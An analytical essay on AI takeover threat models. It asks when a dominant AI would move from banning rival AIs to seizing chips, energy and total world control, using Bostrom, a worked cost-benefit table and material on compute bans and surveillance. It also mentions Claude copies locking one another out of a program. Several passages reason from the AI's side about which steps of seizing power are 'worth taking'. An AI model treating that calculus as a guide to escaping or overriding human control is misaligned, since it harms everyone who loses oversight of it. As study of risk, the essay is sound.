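People and governments usually value each extra unit of a resource less than the last. Few people would stake all their savings on a coin toss that might double them, and a state won't normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets break even on average, so an AI that valued every unit equally would accept them if the odds were slightly better. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, suggests that the United States would probably have refused an even gamble between world domination and destruction, while an AI that cared about the distant future might accept it.

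But this argument is about gambling for gain, and an AI that fears rivals is trying to protect what it has. Limited goals don't remove that motive, as the example of the AI with a million paperclips showed. Limited goals would do much more to stop an AI from seeking total control, because most of what it could gain from that is extra resources.

Human decision-makers also follow rules that don't maximise anything. They settle for a good enough result, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or act as their office seems to require. Bostrom says an AI need not do any of this. It might, though, because models learn from human writing and a misaligned AI could keep some human scruples. A scruple against killing would limit its methods more than its aims, since it could still persuade governments to close their laboratories. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*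 argues that an AI with several objectives has more to weigh and might not choose to control the world. This is a reason to doubt that it would take full control, but a rival could threaten all its objectives at once.

Uncertainty restrains people too. Revolutions often disappoint those who start them, and Bostrom thinks this makes leaders wary of unprecedented steps they can't reverse. A superintelligence might foresee the results better, but it would be attempting something stranger than any revolution. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that success can make a goal obsolete. Americans had a clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but the idea became ambiguous as the country changed. An AI that remade the world might likewise find that its goal no longer clearly applied to anything in it. If it took this danger seriously, it would prefer steps it could undo, such as banning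 training runs, to steps it couldn't easily undo, such as taking the world apart.

### Is a dominant AI one agent?

A group that seizes power has to worry about its own members. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could shut out the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Anyone might end up on the losing side, so each person has a reason to respect the existing rules. Bostrom argues that an AI wouldn't have this problem if it were a single unified agent.

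A dominant AI would probably run as many copies, and it isn't obvious that they would form one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an AI that starts seventeen instances of itself is one agent or seventeen, and whether we should count by model, instance or shared goals. Sharing weights isn't enough to make copies one agent, since copies of one Claude model locked one another out of a program when Anthropic gave them conflicting tasks.

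Hoffman assumes that agents with the same goals would coordinate well enough to count as one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) partly supports this, arguing that copies of a single AI could share goals closely and exchange information very quickly. Palladium argues instead that, without an outside enemy to hold them together, the parts of a singleton would compete for independence, as intelligence agencies, branches of the military and powerful cities do within a state. On this view, the singleton would eventually lose both its unity and its original goal.

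Palladium appeals to results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. But an AI can do without a proof that every copy will stay loyal if it can catch the disloyal ones before they do much harm, perhaps by regularly comparing them with the original.

The number of copies may be a bigger problem. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of acquiring different goals and escaping notice, independently of the others. If the AI needs a thousand copies to enforce a ban, the chance that at least one becomes a rival is about one in a million per year. If it needs a billion copies to run the whole world, the chance is about 63%. Expanding its control could therefore create rivals, and an AI that feared them would have a reason to keep its operation small.

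Bostrom's remaining restraint is the loss of lives and money in conquest. If the United States had fought for world domination during its nuclear monopoly, those losses would have been almost unthinkable. A country with a much bigger lead might disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their people to disarm. This is the most convincing of Bostrom's five comparisons, because an AI with a decisive advantage is by definition far ahead. But disarming a country once is much easier than running it. Hoffman adds that a conqueror can lose valuable trade with its victims.

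Even an AI without any of these restraints would need a motive for each further step toward full control. Fear of rivals would motivate only the steps that make a rival less likely or less harmful.

### When is the next step worth taking?

The earlier inequality, r(1 − k) > f + c, weighs the expected loss from a rival against the risk and cost of preventing it. The same comparison works for a single step, which pays roughly when:

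**(fall in r) × (1 − k) > added f + added c**

Start, as before, from a 50% chance of a rival (r) that would leave the AI with 40% of its goal (k). The other numbers are also invented, and the gains, risks and costs are percentages of the AI's goal:

| Next step | Chance of a rival afterwards | Expected gain | Added risk and cost | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one project | 30% | 12% | 1% | Yes |
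| Impose an AI monopoly | 2% | 16.8% | 3% | Yes |
| Control the inputs | 0.2% | 1.08% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Take total control | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.5% | No |

This AI should take control of chips and energy and stop there. If controlling those inputs would add more than 1.08% in risk and cost, it should stop at the AI monopoly.

An AI can get nearly all the gain from full control without taking the last step from decisive advantage to full control. Comparing full control only with doing nothing can therefore overstate the value of that step. In that comparison, full control would seem to gain the AI about 30% of its goal, against 5% in risk and other losses.

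The result depends on the last step to full control carrying some risk or other losses. An AI whose lead was so large that this step added less than 0.06% in risk and losses should take it, even for so small a benefit. The most powerful AIs would therefore have the least reason to stop short, unless running everything made their own copies harder to control.

### Long plans and small risks

A small yearly risk can add up to a large one for an AI that plans far enough ahead. Suppose that even with control of the inputs, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a rival appears. The chance that this happens at least once is about 1% over a century, but about 63% over ten thousand years. Taking total control would also be risky, but if it ended the danger of rivals, the AI would have to take that risk only once.

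But a late rival would probably do less harm than an early one, as with lapses in surveillance. If the harm starts at 60% of the AI's goal and halves for every ten years later that the rival appears, the expected losses over the AI's entire future add up to about 0.09% of its goal, which is still too little to justify total control in the example. Planning far ahead pushes an AI towards total control mainly when attack is so much easier than defence that even a late and tiny rival could ruin it.

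For an AI with almost no tolerance for risk, the choice again depends on whether acting or waiting is riskier. In the example, total control lowers the chance of a rival by 0.1 percentage points, so the AI should take the rest of the world only if doing so carries less risk than that.

### If anyone could build a rival at home

An AI monopoly gets harder to enforce as training AI takes less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous rival takes 16,000 H100s today, a thousand times MIRI's proposed limit for unmonitored chips. Sixteen H100s would be enough in a little over six years if the requirement fell threefold each year, and in less than two if it fell sixtyfold. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become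 infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Epoch AI found that a gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Training a model takes far more compute than running one. But if people could train a rival on such a chip, monitoring data centres would no longer be enough, and the dominant AI would also have to monitor or confiscate ordinary computers.

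AI may never become that cheap to train. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growing computing budgets may explain most of the measured improvement in algorithms, because some of the most important methods help much more at large scale. Someone with one chip would then miss most of the savings that a large laboratory gets.

The dominant AI could also ban research that makes AI cheaper, as MIRI's draft treaty does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments might enforce such a ban. About half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Watching the researchers may be easier, since probably only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Scher's 28 proposed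 measures include rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' computers.

Scher guesses that outlawing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the six years in the example would become 60 to 600 years. That would give a dominant AI plenty of time to get so far ahead that a newcomer would hardly matter.

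But a secret project may not need human researchers for much longer. Scher points out that once AIs can do the research, the project needs only compute, and considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for enforcement. A dominant AI would then have a reason to take the most capable AI assistants away from people, or to ensure that chips ran only models it had approved. Its control might grow from banning a few giant training runs to deciding what every advanced chip could do.

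### Is a ban on rivals already world control?

Some people think that a dominant AI could suppress rivals and otherwise leave the world alone. One commenter in Grace's reading group argues that it could tolerate many other AIs as long as it predictably limited their power. Another imagines a singleton that specialises in a single task. Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed that people deliberately build something similar, a powerful but limited "AI Nanny" that would delay superintelligence until people had worked out how to create it safely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a similar bargain between countries, in which the leader shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promises not to interfere in the others' affairs, in return for non-proliferation.

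Others doubt that reliable enforcement could stay so limited. A third commenter in the reading group points out that a small AI could hide for tens of thousands of years while it improved or copied itself, and that clearing them all out "could be quite an involved process". Bostrom's thought experiment, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, shows how a ban might widen. If nuclear bombs were easy to make from common materials, governments might ban all research in nuclear physics. If that failed, they might try to eliminate all glass, metal or sources of electric current. The equivalent for AI would be to ban computer science and then computers.

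Bostrom argues that a world with such dangers would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He calculates that monitoring everyone through wearable cameras and microphones would take less than 1% of the world's economic output, assuming it cost $140 per person a year. A dominant AI could easily afford that.

Both sides have a good case, partly because they mean different things by control. A ban on rival AIs can forbid very little and still need enormous power behind it. It has to hold against whichever government most wants to break it, so the AI must be able to inspect that government's military bases and defeat its army. The AI must also keep every country from growing strong enough to overturn the ban later. As *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* puts it, an AI in this position has the power even when it chooses not to use it. People might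 still elect parliaments, set taxes and run schools, but only as long as the AI didn't object.

A reliable ban on rivals comes very close to full control if full control means that no human power can reverse the arrangement. But the ban doesn't require the AI to control people in the sense of governing their lives or taking their land, and that difference could matter more to the people living under the AI than anything else about it.

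A narrow ban might still lead to total control, however. Once the AI has inspectors in every data centre and forces that no army can resist, taking further control involves much less effort and risk. In the example, total control was not worth taking because its benefit was only 0.06%, while the added risk and resources used came to 0.5%. If the machinery for enforcing the ban cut that 0.5% to 0.05%, total control would become worth taking. Scher sees a similar danger with human governments, which might use the tools for enforcing a research ban to carry out political repression.

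An AI that relied on persuasion would not need most of this machinery, but it would probably still want some means of force in reserve if it worried about the distant future.

### What the wish for resources adds

Fear of rivals does little to explain why an AI that already controls chips and energy would go on to take control of everything else. A more obvious reason for it to take cities, farms and forests is that it has a use for the land and matter. If taking them would let it achieve another 5% of its goal, it would gain more than eighty times the 0.06% it gets from making rivals rarer.

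Hoffman explains why conquest might tempt an AI more than it tempts people. Much of a country's wealth lies in its people's skills, and a human conqueror destroys a lot of that value by enslaving them. But an AI could copy itself onto captured computers and perhaps use them as well as their former owners did. In Hoffman's model, a stronger agent conquers a weaker one when it expects to gain more from the captured resources than from spending the same effort elsewhere, whether or not it fears the weaker agent. Potential victims can sometimes remove the temptation by making their hardware useless to a conqueror.

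We can separate the two motives by asking whether the AI would take the same step if it knew that nobody could ever build a rival. It would then have no reason to forbid a laboratory from training a model, although it might still want the laboratory's chips. It might want chip factories and power stations even more. Someone who saw an AI seize the world's chips couldn't tell whether it feared competitors or just wanted more computing power. If it also seized the farmland, it more likely wanted resources, had a goal that concerned how people live, or expected people to damage its machines.

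An AI with modest needs has little use for farmland, so it is the most likely to stop at a ban on rivals. An AI with a use for every atom would try to take everything even if it had no rivals to fear, so fear of rivals might change the order of events more than the outcome. If it wanted only resources, it could start with deserts or space, where people might hardly resist, but fear of a competitor would force it to start with laboratories and chip factories.
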